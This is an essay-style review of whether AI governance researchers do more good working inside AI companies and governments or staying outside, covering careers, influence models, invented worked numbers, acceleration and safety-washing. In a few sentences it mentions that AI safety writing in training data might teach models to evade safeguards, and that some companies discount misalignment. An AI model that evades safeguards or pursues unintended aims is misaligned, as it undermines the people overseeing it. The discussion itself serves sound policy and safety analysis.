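# Working inside AI companies and governments as a way for AI governance researchers to influence decisions

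## What working inside means and how AI governance researchers came to do it

AI governance is the study and shaping of the rules, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Jade Leung, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that laboratories, journalists and non-governmental organisations help govern AI alongside governments, and that reputation, money and the movement of talent, as well as law, can steer it.

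Researchers who want to affect a decision can publish for the people who will make it, put pressure on them through campaigns and the press, or work beside them. The last approach has no settled name. *Dedicated service* is a descriptive label for it, meaning full-time work by a governance researcher inside an AI company or a government to inform and influence its decisions. An insider is someone who does this work, while an outsider tries to influence the same decisions from a university, think tank, campaign or newspaper.

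The definition of working inside depends as much on a person's purpose as on where they work. It excludes an engineer who joins a company to build its models and a lobbyist who only presents the company's views to legislators. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because the same policy team may advise the company's managers and also represent them in public.

### Forms of inside work

Inside posts differ in who pays, who directs the work and what authority comes with it. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a long review of research on the subject, maps the key actors in AI, the levers each holds, and the pathways by which other people can influence how those actors use them. The distinction between levers and pathways helps describe a post's authority, since a board that can halt a research programme holds a lever, while someone who briefs the board can only influence how it is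 used.

| Form | Who pays | Who directs the work | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The company or government | Its managers | Depends on the post, from drafting papers to running a team |
| Secondee (on a temporary posting) | Usually the home institution | The host, within an agreed remit | Mostly advisory |
| Political appointee | The government | The politician who made the appointment | Can be high, but rarely outlasts the politician |
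| Paid adviser | The organisation that wants the advice | The adviser, on questions the client sets | None of its own; rests on access |
| Board member | The company, if anyone | Nobody day to day; legal duties apply | A formal vote on strategy and senior managers |
| Embedded evaluator (a tester with staff-like access) | An independent body | The independent body | Can inspect and report, but not decide |

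Employees, secondees and political appointees clearly fit the definition of dedicated service. Paid advisers and board members are borderline cases because most serve part-time. Embedded evaluators may spend all their working hours inside a company, but the arrangement is designed so that they answer to someone else.

People can influence a company without being employed by it, and many salaried staff have little influence. Allan Dafoe, the founding director of GovAI, told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he was already informally advising DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg while he still ran GovAI. Secondments can also take place between companies, as well as from research institutes to companies or ministries. Maas listed seconding engineers between rival laboratories as one way companies could monitor one another.

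### The organisations they join

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models. This use of "frontier" is recent. When Dafoe explained his job to 80,000 Hours, he called the word almost a term of art and applied it to large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini.

Much of the governance work inside these companies concerns the safety framework, a company's written policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it. If a model comes close to having that capability, the policy calls for stronger protection, such as tighter security against theft, limits on what users can do, or a delay in release. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google has the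 Frontier Safety Framework, which Dafoe says grew out of his team's work on dangerous capabilities.

Each step involves judgement. A governance researcher on the staff can help choose the thresholds, design the tests, and decide whether an ambiguous result counts as crossing a threshold. But the framework belongs to the company, and its managers can rewrite it unless a law prevents them.

Governments have set up AI security institutes to test advanced AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes let researchers do technical work on advanced AI as public servants. Few such jobs existed when people in the field first began to recommend government careers.

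### How the idea took shape

That recommendation goes back at least to 2017, when Miles Brundage was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also housed GovAI in its early years. His *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* defined AI policy as the analysis and practice of "societal decision-making about AI", a phrase he chose to include more than governments. He distinguished policy researchers, who develop and assess ideas, from policy practitioners, who put them into effect in a company or government. He added that one person could do some of both, and that research could be done in government or industry as well as in universities.

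He advised practitioners to get into the most influential relevant position they could reach. The higher their level in a government or major AI company, the better their chance of determining policy as AI matured. Since nobody knew which institution would matter most, he told them to build skills and contacts, watch for openings, and move when a change in the political climate favoured one agency over another.

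Brundage's argument for direct experience rested on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and seldom write down. He thought a newcomer could learn which levers to pull, who the key people are, and which issues are politically off the table only by working in or around governments and companies. This argument is separate from the one about seniority, because a junior official may learn a great deal about how a ministry works without changing anything in it.

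The guide also gave reasons for caution. Brundage expected years to pass before practice, as opposed to research, became especially critical for long-term AI issues, and he urged people with research experience to seriously consider research. He would confidently recommend only safety, ethics, policy and security roles at DeepMind, and only roles in the policy, safety and security teams at OpenAI. He warned that well-meaning people could do harm, for instance by telling officials that machine intelligence confers a strategic advantage and so encouraging an arms race. He did not know where in government people should do long-term work, but his suggestions included the defence and intelligence agencies and the White House science office.

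Even so, the field included AI companies from early on. Brundage's guide gave a nearly complete list of places doing long-term policy and strategy research, and three of the eight were laboratories building AI: DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. For a researcher of that generation, taking a job at a company could look like changing employers within one small field. The guide is now well over five years old, and its publisher warns that the content is probably out of date, but it is of historical interest because it presented working inside as plain career advice.

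### Four accounts of how research reaches a decision

Brundage told people where to direct their efforts. Others tried to explain how research, or the people who do it, affects decisions, and Maas presented four of these explanations together.

Ben Garfinkel, who has since led GovAI, described three pathways to influence. A person can become a decision-maker or get close enough to influence one, spread good ideas that decision-makers pick up, or develop such ideas and make them credible. Holding office is a pathway in its own right here, and the three can support one another, since an adviser with access is of little use without ideas to propose and a good proposal may go unread unless someone brings it to decision-makers.

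In her conversation with the Future of Life Institute, Leung described first asking who will make the important decisions, then working backwards to the research that could change those decisions. She divided these people into two groups. One develops and deploys AI, and includes companies, laboratories and their researchers. The other shapes the legislation, markets and research culture in which the first group works. With a single company, a researcher might try to shift its priorities if they seem wrong, or might accept them and suggest a better way to pursue them, such as coordinating more with other developers.

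She wanted to be able to explain how a given piece of research would influence a decision. But she cautioned that this standard alone would make a lot of useful work look worthless, because basic description of who controls computing power or talent isn't aimed at a particular decision and still improves later work. The caveat is somewhat relevant to inside posts, where somebody is usually waiting for an answer to a particular question.

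Dafoe called his version the *asset-decision model*. He argued that chief executives, generals, diplomats, activists or AI researchers will at some point make impactful decisions, and that research should provide assets that help them decide well. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) counted among these assets not only technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers and the credibility and connections that get them a hearing.

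He contrasted this with what he called the product model, in which research is valuable for its written answers to specific questions. Vaccine research fits that model well, since everyone knows what the product should do, but in his view AI governance research does not. By his own rough estimate, 80 per cent of its value lies in expertise, reputation, networks, and the training and placing of junior people, rather than in the written product. He thought that aiming at good papers might still be the best way to produce these other assets.

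Dafoe supported the argument with the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H.G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger. But the outcome depended on details nobody could have planned for decades earlier, including Soviet–American bargaining, espionage, and the temperaments of a few officials. By Dafoe's account, the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer; General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that the field needed adaptable experts with trusted access to those who hold power "in the room".

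The case is a good argument against relying on plans alone, but a weaker argument for access, because the plan failed even though outstanding experts had helped to write it. Dafoe would say that the experts lacked control of the later stages. A more sceptical reader could say that relations between the two powers left little that any adviser could achieve.

The fourth account comes from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. According to Maas's summary, Baum listed five avenues, including improving current AI governance, supporting the communities that work on it, and improving the underlying conditions of governance. People could help with any of these whether or not they held an official position, so on this view the choice of employer looks secondary.

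Only Garfinkel treated getting into or close to power as a separate route to influence. The advisers Dafoe described could work inside or outside the organisation, as long as people trusted them. Leung said in 2019 that researchers should provide insights to decision-makers, which they can do from a university.

### Which organisation to join

People who favour inside work can disagree about where to do it because they have different expectations of what AI will become. In one of the several perspectives Dafoe distinguished, people expect a single system, vastly more capable than any human, to emerge rapidly and soon. Their priority is to help the small number of groups most likely to build it with culture, organisation and safety expertise, which points towards working inside a few companies.

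Others regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or steam power, whose dangers come through war, inequality, surveillance or the decay of public debate. Dafoe called many of these structural risks, meaning harms for which no one person or firm is clearly to blame. If structural risks dominate, existing institutions will shape the outcome, and the useful jobs are spread across ministries, regulators and international bodies. Dafoe was uncertain enough about which perspective was right that he wanted a broad portfolio.

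Leung told the Future of Life Institute that the field focused much of its attention on private laboratories. She saw good reasons for this, since they were developing the technology, but she also suspected that researchers liked dealing with laboratories because the people there were familiar and thought as they did. She doubted that concentrating on so few institutions so early was a good strategy, though she was unsure what to recommend instead and found the conversations at the United Nations noisy.

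There is also a case for not getting too close to any one organisation. In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) suggested looking for actions that an organisation would be happy to take but would not think of itself. Finding them requires a deep understanding of how the organisation thinks and what its incentives are, which favours somebody who has worked there. It also requires an outside view to notice the organisation's blind spots, and the same person may not have both for long.

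### Two careers

Leung and Dafoe both ended up taking inside posts themselves, and their careers show what the move looked like.

Leung trained as an engineer. In 2018 she was at the Future of Humanity Institute, where she studied relations between large technology firms and governments, especially the American and Chinese national security and defence arms. By 2019 she was GovAI's Head of Research and Partnerships. In her research at the time, she drew on the history of biotechnology, cryptography and aerospace in the United States to study how government, companies and scientists had competed or cooperated over each.

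Leung was at first wary of working with some parts of the state. In a workshop published as Leung and Baum (2018), *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, she argued that researchers could do little useful work with American national security bodies at that stage and might do considerable harm. She thought these bodies were more competent than people assumed, and saw no precedent for them responding to a warning about long-term risk without seeking military advantage. Baum was less worried. He said officials had already read the headlines about runaway AI, and their outlooks varied too much for them to be treated as a bloc. Both agreed that trust takes a long time to build and that starting early might help.

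Leung, who had studied the relations between firms and states, went on to work for both. At OpenAI she led the counterpart to Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind. She then joined the British government, and when Dafoe spoke to 80,000 Hours she was chief technology officer of what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Her move into government does not contradict what she said in 2018, because the testing institute is a different kind of body from the defence agencies she had warned about.

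Dafoe came from the social sciences. According to the Lawfare interview *Allan Dafoe*, he was an associate professor at Oxford and director of GovAI, and had earlier studied peace between liberal states and how reputation and honour contribute to causing wars. Around 2021 he left GovAI for DeepMind. By the time of the interview he was Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance and led a team he described as quite small.

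The team's remit shows that such a job can combine research and advice. The team tests models for dangerous capabilities, forecasts when new ones will arrive, and tries to foresee what more powerful AI will bring. It also advises DeepMind, Google and, in Dafoe's words, "really all of society", on subjects including norms, regulation and institutions. For much of this it relies on partner teams in technical safety, responsibility and policy. A governance researcher who joins a company of that size works alongside many people with overlapping duties, which makes it hard to say afterwards who changed what.

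Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he made the move because from inside he could better understand the decisions the company faced and advise many of the people making them, instead of the two he had advised before. He also believed that in pivotal moments much depends on the character and ideas of a few individuals, and he thought highly of Hassabis and Legg's wisdom and concern for safety. He was describing his employers, however, which may have influenced his assessment.

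This is in tension with Dafoe's own scholarship. He wrote his doctoral work on technological determinism, the view that human choices do little to alter the course of technology, and he holds a moderate version of it. As he put it in the interview, a new technology opens a door, and military and economic competition pushes everyone through. Efforts to change that course often meet equal resistance. He would put effort where the resistance is weakest, and he seems to think this happens in moments of crisis. If he is right, an insider might have little to show for years of work and then matter a great deal in one week, which would make inside work very hard to evaluate from its ordinary results.

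Garfinkel stayed outside. He had included becoming a decision-maker, or getting close to one, in his list of pathways, but at the time of Dafoe's interview he was still GovAI's executive director. Dafoe gave him much of the credit for GovAI producing more good work and more good people since the change in leadership. So GovAI stayed productive after its founder left, and it kept training people whom companies and governments could hire.

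### How many have gone inside

Figures on the size of this movement are poor. Brundage estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems of the future, but his estimate is years old, measures work rather than people, and does not separate insiders from outsiders. Leung said in 2019 that very few people worked in AI governance, even compared with technical AI safety, itself a tiny field. Dafoe, asked about GovAI, named Leung, Brundage, Markus Anderljung, Robert Trager and the economist Anton Korinek among those who had passed through. A list like this leaves out people who took posts but never became prominent.

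It would be hard to decide whom to include in a proper census. Companies spread governance work across teams with names like policy, responsibility, safety and planning, so job titles are a poor guide, and civil servants often have no public staff page. Publications would not help much either. Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70 per cent of the research on many of its questions, partly because so much of the field's important work is never made public, and memos written for a minister or a chief executive are the least likely to be. The count would also depend on its date, because people change jobs. Leung, for example, went from outsider to company insider to government insider within a few years.

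## The case for going inside, where decisions are made

The argument for working inside a company or a government starts from how few organisations make the most important decisions about AI. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy in the US government* describes the US federal government as probably the world's most consequential regulator of AI, because it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. The August 2024 update of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) named only those three and Meta as leading companies. If so few organisations make the decisions, a researcher who wants to influence them has reason to join one.

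A small number of organisations can still contain many separate decision-makers. The government guide lists three White House offices, five departments or groups of agencies, and about ten congressional committees that readers might aim for. It warns that the people who matter most may change from one year to the next. Someone who joins one of these offices may find that another office settles the question they came to work on.

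### Why outsiders are at a disadvantage

People who favour inside work also believe that outsiders learn of many decisions late or never. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that it is a mistake to treat any large organisation as a single decision-maker. Above about 1,000 people, managers have to delegate. Junior staff settle some questions, and more senior people get involved only if a question is important or enough people disagree about it. An outsider may therefore write to the chief executive about a question that more junior staff will settle.

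Rohin Shah heads the Google DeepMind team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). In December 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that two or three years earlier, safety researchers had liked the idea of adding more writing about AI safety to models' training text, so that the models could help with safety research. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering such writing out, partly because it might teach a model how to evade safeguards. Shah told the story to explain why he distrusts binding company commitments, but it also shows that an important choice can be part of a technical process, and that an outsider might learn of it only after the company has trained the model.

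Another premise is that there are more good ideas than people who can carry them out. The government guide says that implementation, which includes getting details right, handling disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up, is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of the policy. Shah said that his own team knows of many useful things to do but can only do a few at a time. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. He therefore advised outsiders to think of companies as apathetic and busy rather than hostile, and to show them exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else.

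The evidence for this premise is weaker than its popularity suggests. Shah was talking about technical safety, and he most wanted to hire software engineers who would "do the obvious thing and land it", which doesn't prove that companies are short of governance researchers. The government guide uses American opioid policy as its example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths rose through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase. This looks more like a failure to foresee how the threat would change than a failure to carry out a good idea.

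The last premise is that decision-makers rely on other people's judgement. Politicians cannot become experts on everything they vote on. According to the government guide, they often defer to agency employees or congressional staff, so even fairly junior people can make a big difference. But the guide generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior role takes so long. Junior staff seem to matter when they work closely with someone powerful, as congressional aides do, and much less when several layers of management are in between.

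### How an insider can affect a decision

Researchers on the inside get information while a question is still open. At a company, they can often see test results and use models before the public does. They also learn what colleagues would accept as an answer. Nanda found that the people who decide whether to put a safety technique into a frontier model care about four things: whether it works, what else it damages, how much it adds to running costs, and how hard it is to install. Academic papers often neglect the side effects. A monitor that detects users planning cybercrime is little use if it also shuts out many ordinary users, and a researcher who has never had to satisfy a product team may not think to check for this.

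An insider may also write the text that others edit. The person who writes the first draft chooses the definitions and the options, and busy reviewers will probably spend more time correcting what is on the page than adding what is missing. Nanda described a similar effect in software, where it is much easier to ask colleagues to accept finished code than to ask an engineer to write it on the promise that it will be worthwhile.

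Setting the agenda can matter even when nobody is opposed. Nanda used to assume that any project that would make the company money was already being done, and that any other project wouldn't be allowed, but he now thinks this was badly wrong. Many investors search for mispriced shares for a living, but companies generally don't employ people to search the whole firm for useful things that nobody has done. He said many safety projects that no one minds, and some that other teams would welcome, would happen very late or not at all unless a safety team took them on. He attributed this to people being busy and to machine-learning engineers' habit of fixing the problems they can already see. Because this kind of influence doesn't require winning an argument, it may be common but leave little trace.

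Some jobs come with the power to approve or block a decision. Shah said that before every launch, Google DeepMind tests whether a model will do things like help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and that the company doesn't launch the model if the results are bad enough. The people who choose the tests and the cut-off points therefore help decide whether a model launches, even if someone else gives the formal approval. How much influence they have depends on who can overrule them, which Shah did not discuss. If a dispute ends up with the most senior person, as Nanda described, then a formal veto lower down mostly delays the decision and draws attention to the objection.

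Most posts carry no such power, and their holders depend on trust. Nanda advised looking for overlap between what colleagues want today and what will matter for safety later. Other teams may support a technique for their own reasons, and once it is running, adding a safety-relevant variant will be easier for them than accepting a whole new component. The company guide says dissent is usually far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, and it suggests spending almost all of one's time on doing the job well. According to the government guide, trust in Washington depends partly on knowing the subject and partly on being likeable, because colleagues often settle things in informal conversation.

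Earning trust in this way takes time away from the researcher's original purpose, and it may not work. The company guide says that a conscientious employee can become part of an organisation's "conscience", especially at a smaller firm. But it also says that raising complaints or resigning will often make no difference and could backfire, and that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. It describes such influence as a bonus on top of other useful work. The guide's publisher highly recommends some of these jobs, but its cautious endorsement of internal influence counts against joining a company only to take part in its internal debates.

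Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that an employee can strengthen leaders who would decide well anyway, a reason for joining that doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. He saw wisdom and concern for safety in Hassabis and Legg, but he also looked for the technical and organisational skill to carry out hard choices, since good intentions with "clumsy hands" may still end badly. This reasoning works only if the researcher has judged the leaders correctly, and only while they remain in charge.

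### When a crisis opens a choice

The strongest hopes for inside work depend on unusual moments. Dafoe wanted experts to be ready for them with competence and credibility rather than finished plans. According to the government guide, an advantage of public service is that people already inside can act on chances to make policy, which open and close quickly.

Some evidence suggests that decision-makers see crises this way themselves. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent tailored questionnaires to twelve decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society in North America and Europe, and presented the answers as portraits of fictional people. The questionnaires covered thirteen "levers of power", ranging from formal governance and regulators to norms, personal relationships and the labels people use. Most respondents felt able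 to make major changes in their own organisations, notably during external upheaval. A senior rabbi described reimagining centuries of tradition within days when the pandemic forced services online.

Evidence from a congregation may not apply to a government ministry, however, and people may overrate their own power. Mackenzie and colleagues said that their findings might not generalise and that they had not looked for statistical correlations. They offered five hypotheses for others to test, including that formal methods are falling behind while informal ones gain leverage, and that informal influence remains elitist and siloed. If both are true, insiders have an advantage because informal channels are becoming more influential while remaining closed to most people, which should worry anyone who wants the public to have a say in AI policy.

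A senator in the same study said he could not consider all the important details of so many issues without interest groups' help. He checked their claims independently and asked them who disagreed. If he later found a major objection they had kept from him, he discounted their view at once. So an honest outsider can get a hearing from a powerful person, at least in a legislature. But few of the respondents dealt regularly with interest groups outside their institutions.

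### A model release

Suppose a company is preparing to release a new model. The steps here are simplified, and real companies follow different procedures, but these steps show where a governance researcher might act.

Months before the release, engineers choose the model's training data and design. The researcher has little standing in these discussions, but can ask what the company will need to know about the finished model and make sure someone has time to find out. Colleagues then write the tests and set the thresholds for the company's safety framework. The researcher can contribute a lot here, because it is easier to agree on a strict threshold before anyone knows whether the model will cross it.

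Then the results arrive, and one is ambiguous because the model helped testers with some steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure but not others. If the researcher writes the summary for senior managers, they must choose whether to call this a pass with reservations or a possible failure. They can also propose something between launching and cancelling, such as starting with a small group of users. Shah's account suggests that late proposals have a better chance if they adjust filters outside the model, which is much easier than changing the model itself because of all the requirements the model has to meet. A researcher who knows this might ask for a better filter by Friday, whereas an outsider might call for retraining.

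The product, legal and security teams each defend their own concerns, and if they can't agree, the decision goes to an executive. By then the researcher may have only one page of advice or a few minutes in a meeting to influence it. After the launch, users find ways to misuse the model, and the company updates its filters. The researcher can help here too, by getting managers to agree in advance on what would make them restrict or withdraw the model.

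An outsider could have influenced the threshold by publishing a good testing method beforehand, and could have criticised the launch afterwards. Such work does reach companies, and Shah said that research by Redwood Research, a separate organisation, had influenced how he thinks about monitoring AI systems. But an outsider would probably not have known about the ambiguous result in the days when managers were deciding how to respond.

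### A policy memo

Suppose a minister wants advice on whether AI companies should have to report serious incidents. The head of a team of officials turns the request into a question. "Should we legislate?" and "How soon could we start receiving reports?" would lead to quite different papers, so a researcher who helps word the question has already had some influence.

The researcher drafts a paper with three options and sends it to other departments. The finance ministry asks about the cost, the business ministry objects to the burden on small firms, and the security services want the reports kept secret. Responding to these comments can make a good draft much weaker. The researcher needs to know which objections the minister will take seriously and which can be resolved by changing the wording. A senior official then cuts the paper from eight pages to two, and the minister chooses an option,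 perhaps after talking to a trusted adviser who has read only the summary.

After a ministry decides to require reports of serious AI incidents, it still has to write the rule. Its lawyers will ask what makes an incident serious, who must report it and how quickly. A definition that requires an injury would leave out near misses, which might be the most useful reports. An official still working on the policy can catch this omission. Outsiders can catch it too if the ministry publishes a draft for comment, but they may see only the final text.

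Few officials take part in every step. A public servant in *Levers of Power* who works on AI policy does research and analysis for senior civil servants and observes government meetings, but takes no part in drawing up regulations. A post like that would give a researcher early information and some drafting work, but not much say over the result. Mistakes can also last longer in government because, according to the government guide, undoing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report or changing a company's practice.

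### Ten people in a careless company

Both stories assume that colleagues are willing to listen. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company where most are not. Its leaders occasionally talk about the dangers of advanced AI but don't take seriously the possibility of misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Ten employees are really concerned about it but have little political capital. All they can do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

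Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, argued that ten thoughtful people in this position could still substantially reduce the risk. He pictured a company run like a startup, where the people who do a job largely decide how to do it. The ten would be fairly free to do what they thought best as long as their work used few resources and didn't inconvenience anybody else. Many more people who share their concern would be working elsewhere and could prepare research for them to use, so part of the insiders' role would be to bring that research into the company.

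His argument depends on how many such people a company already has. Shlegeris wanted every major AI developer to have at least some of them, and thought having ten was much better than having none. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he expected many employees to try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more would add much less. This goes against the usual advice to prefer responsible employers. If Shlegeris is right, a careful person may contribute the most at a company with little concern for safety, provided the company lets them do anything about it.

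He applied the same reasoning to people thinking of leaving. In the discussion below the essay, he said he had talked to many people who had left leading AI companies because they thought their employer was not cautious enough. Most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advised people considering leaving to stay if the company had very few safety staff, depending on their skills. But another commenter argued that people who quit knew more than anyone else about what they could achieve inside, so their departure may be evidence that they couldn't achieve much.

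Other readers doubted that the ten could carry out even easy measures. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that virtually every useful measure makes someone's work harder, although he later allowed that some would cause only a little trouble. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the group having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The same critic guessed that they would get about 0.3 per cent, because ten people among a thousand researchers are only 1 per cent of the staff and the company would value their work less than other people's. He still thought they could do useful safety work with that.

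The critic also objected that Shlegeris had assumed a well-chosen group, and that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. A reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need political savvy that is unusual in the field. This is perhaps the most practical point in the discussion for anyone deciding whether to take a job, because it means concern about AI risk is not enough of a qualification.

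The possibility of exclusion is harder to answer. A company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people known to worry about misalignment, or move its most advanced project to a small trusted group. The ten would keep their jobs but have no say in the decisions that mattered most. Shlegeris was describing a hypothetical company, so his essay can't show how likely this is. It makes a good case that the first few concerned employees are worth more than later ones, but it doesn't establish how much they are worth.

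### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the case for going inside depends on. Suppose that a company will make five important safety decisions over two years. An insider is present at 40 per cent of them, which is two, and each time raises the chance of the safer choice by 5 percentage points. An outsider comments publicly on all five and raises the chance by 1 point each time. To find how many decisions each person can expect to change, multiply the number of decisions by the share they take part in and by the change in probability:

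- Insider: 5 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.10
- Outsider: 5 × 1.00 × 0.01 = 0.05

The insider's expected number of changed decisions is twice as high, but it is still only 0.10. About nine out of ten such insiders would work for two years without changing any of the five decisions.

Whether the insider or the outsider comes out ahead depends on figures that nobody knows. If the insider adds only 2 points, the insider's result is 5 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.04, and the outsider does better. The two are equal if the insider adds 2.5 points, or if the insider adds 5 points but attends only one decision in five.

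The decisions may also differ in importance. If one matters ten times as much as each of the others, it counts as ten ordinary decisions.

| Invented case | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal decisions, insider adds 5 points | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Five equal decisions, insider adds 2 points | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One decision counts as ten, insider present at it and one other | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| One decision counts as ten, insider present at two others | 0.10 | 0.14 |

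The insider's advantage is now very large, but it disappears if they are not present for the decision that outweighs the rest. Dafoe's emphasis on crises and the worry about a small trusted group matter so much because both concern who will be present for that decision.

The 5 points should also measure counterfactual influence, the difference between what the company decides and what it would have decided without this person. If the company would otherwise have hired someone almost as careful, who would have added 3 points, the insider adds only 2, and the outsider is ahead again. The company guide doubts that replacement matters this much. In discussing harmful jobs, which people sometimes defend by saying that another applicant would do the same work anyway, it says that a job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate. It also says that replaceability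 is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

Finally, any harm the researcher does by joining must be subtracted from the total. Their work might help powerful AI arrive sooner, or their presence might improve a careless company's reputation. If this harm is as bad as losing 0.06 of a safer decision, the insider's 0.10 falls to 0.04, which is less than the outsider's 0.05. If the harm is greater than 0.10, joining does more harm than good.

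## The case for staying outside, with independence and public pressure

People who argue for staying outside often begin with the harm an insider may do. Competition pushes frontier AI companies to hurry, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the development of such systems. Researchers and engineers do this directly, while people in sales, fundraising or recruitment do it by making the company more successful. This harm is usually called acceleration, which means that powerful AI arrives sooner and everyone has less time to reduce its risks.

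### Acceleration

Safety work can also accelerate AI. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. It is widely considered an alignment technique, a way to get AI systems to do what people want, and it does make models easier to control. It also makes them more useful, which attracts customers and investors, whose money can fund the next model. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field, but still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, though people disagree sharply about which research has done so.

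Governance researchers face a milder version of this problem. A credible safety framework may help a company win cautious customers, and a well-run launch review may lead to an earlier release than a chaotic review would.

The best reply is that roles in safety, security and governance are less likely than most to accelerate AI, and some may even slow it down. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data contributed most to acceleration, and that work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, contributed less. Companies have since made large gains by applying reinforcement learning after the main run, which weakens that distinction. Other distinctions have lasted better. For example, protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful whoever owns it, but promoting a company is useful only if the company deserves to succeed. However, a job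 can change after someone accepts it, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles.

Some people doubt that acceleration is always harmful. If research slows while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could use all that power at once and leave society less time to adapt. OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend developing and releasing AI early. 80,000 Hours pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meanwhile pursuing large ventures to expand computing power. Those ventures cast doubt on his sincerity but don't refute the argument.

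Others say that an unusually responsible company should move quickly to stay ahead of careless ones. This works only if such a company exists, and employees have an obvious motive to believe that they work for it. Its progress may also push rivals to go faster, or its advances may leak to them. However, companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so its gains may also slow its rivals somewhat.

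As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work that mainly speeds up AI progress, but it allows exceptions. Some people think nobody should contribute to AI progress until there is a plan to make it safe. On the more permissive view, acceleration is a good reason to refuse most jobs at AI companies, but a weaker reason to refuse the few that governance researchers usually want. The concern hardly applies to jobs at a government institute that tests models.

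### Would someone else do the work anyway?

80,000 Hours disagrees with people who take a job that accelerates AI and say that refusing it would change nothing because so many others have applied. A job offer suggests that the chosen candidate is better than the next one. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra capable applicant probably increases the total amount of work done. There is also a common-sense moral objection to doing something one believes is harmful, even if somebody else would otherwise do it.

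Some invented figures show how far the defence can go. The work a person adds is their own output, minus the next candidate's output multiplied by the chance that the company would have filled the post. Suppose the person would produce 100 units of work and the next candidate 80:

- If the company would almost certainly have filled the post (95 per cent): 100 − 0.95 × 80 = 24
- If good candidates are scarce (60 per cent): 100 − 0.60 × 80 = 52

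Replaceability removes about three quarters of the person's effect in the first case and about half in the second. It would remove the whole effect only if the company was certain to hire someone just as good. These figures leave out what the next candidate does after being turned down. If that candidate does similar work at a rival, the first person's decision to take the job adds more to the industry's progress than the figures show.

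A researcher who discounts the harm they do because someone else would have taken the job must discount the good they do for the same reason. But the two discounts may differ in size. 80,000 Hours says that safety, governance and security posts can be very hard to fill, so a company may find it easier to replace someone's ordinary product work than their rare skill in reducing risk. Replaceability is therefore a better defence for a safety specialist whose work has commercial side effects than for an engineer who makes models more capable.

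A related defence is that one person's contribution is tiny. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that, with about 6,000 authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the total but might learn a great deal and later influence important decisions. The comparison is misleading if a few teams at a few companies do most of the work that matters, because one person is a much larger share of those teams. A small share of a very large harm can also be serious. 80,000 Hours is wary of this sort of argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't think it is always wrong.

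### Lending a company credibility

Legislators and journalists can't see most of what happens inside a company, so when it hires a respected researcher known as a critic, they may take this as evidence that the company behaves well. The charge of ethics-washing, or safety-washing, is that a company hires such people and publishes statements of concern to gain trust or avoid regulation, while making the same decisions it would have made anyway.

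*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes an unusual version of this, in which AI executives warn that their products could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build them before someone worse does. Tobacco companies, by contrast, denied that smoking was dangerous. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, safety researchers may be lending their names to a selective account of the evidence.

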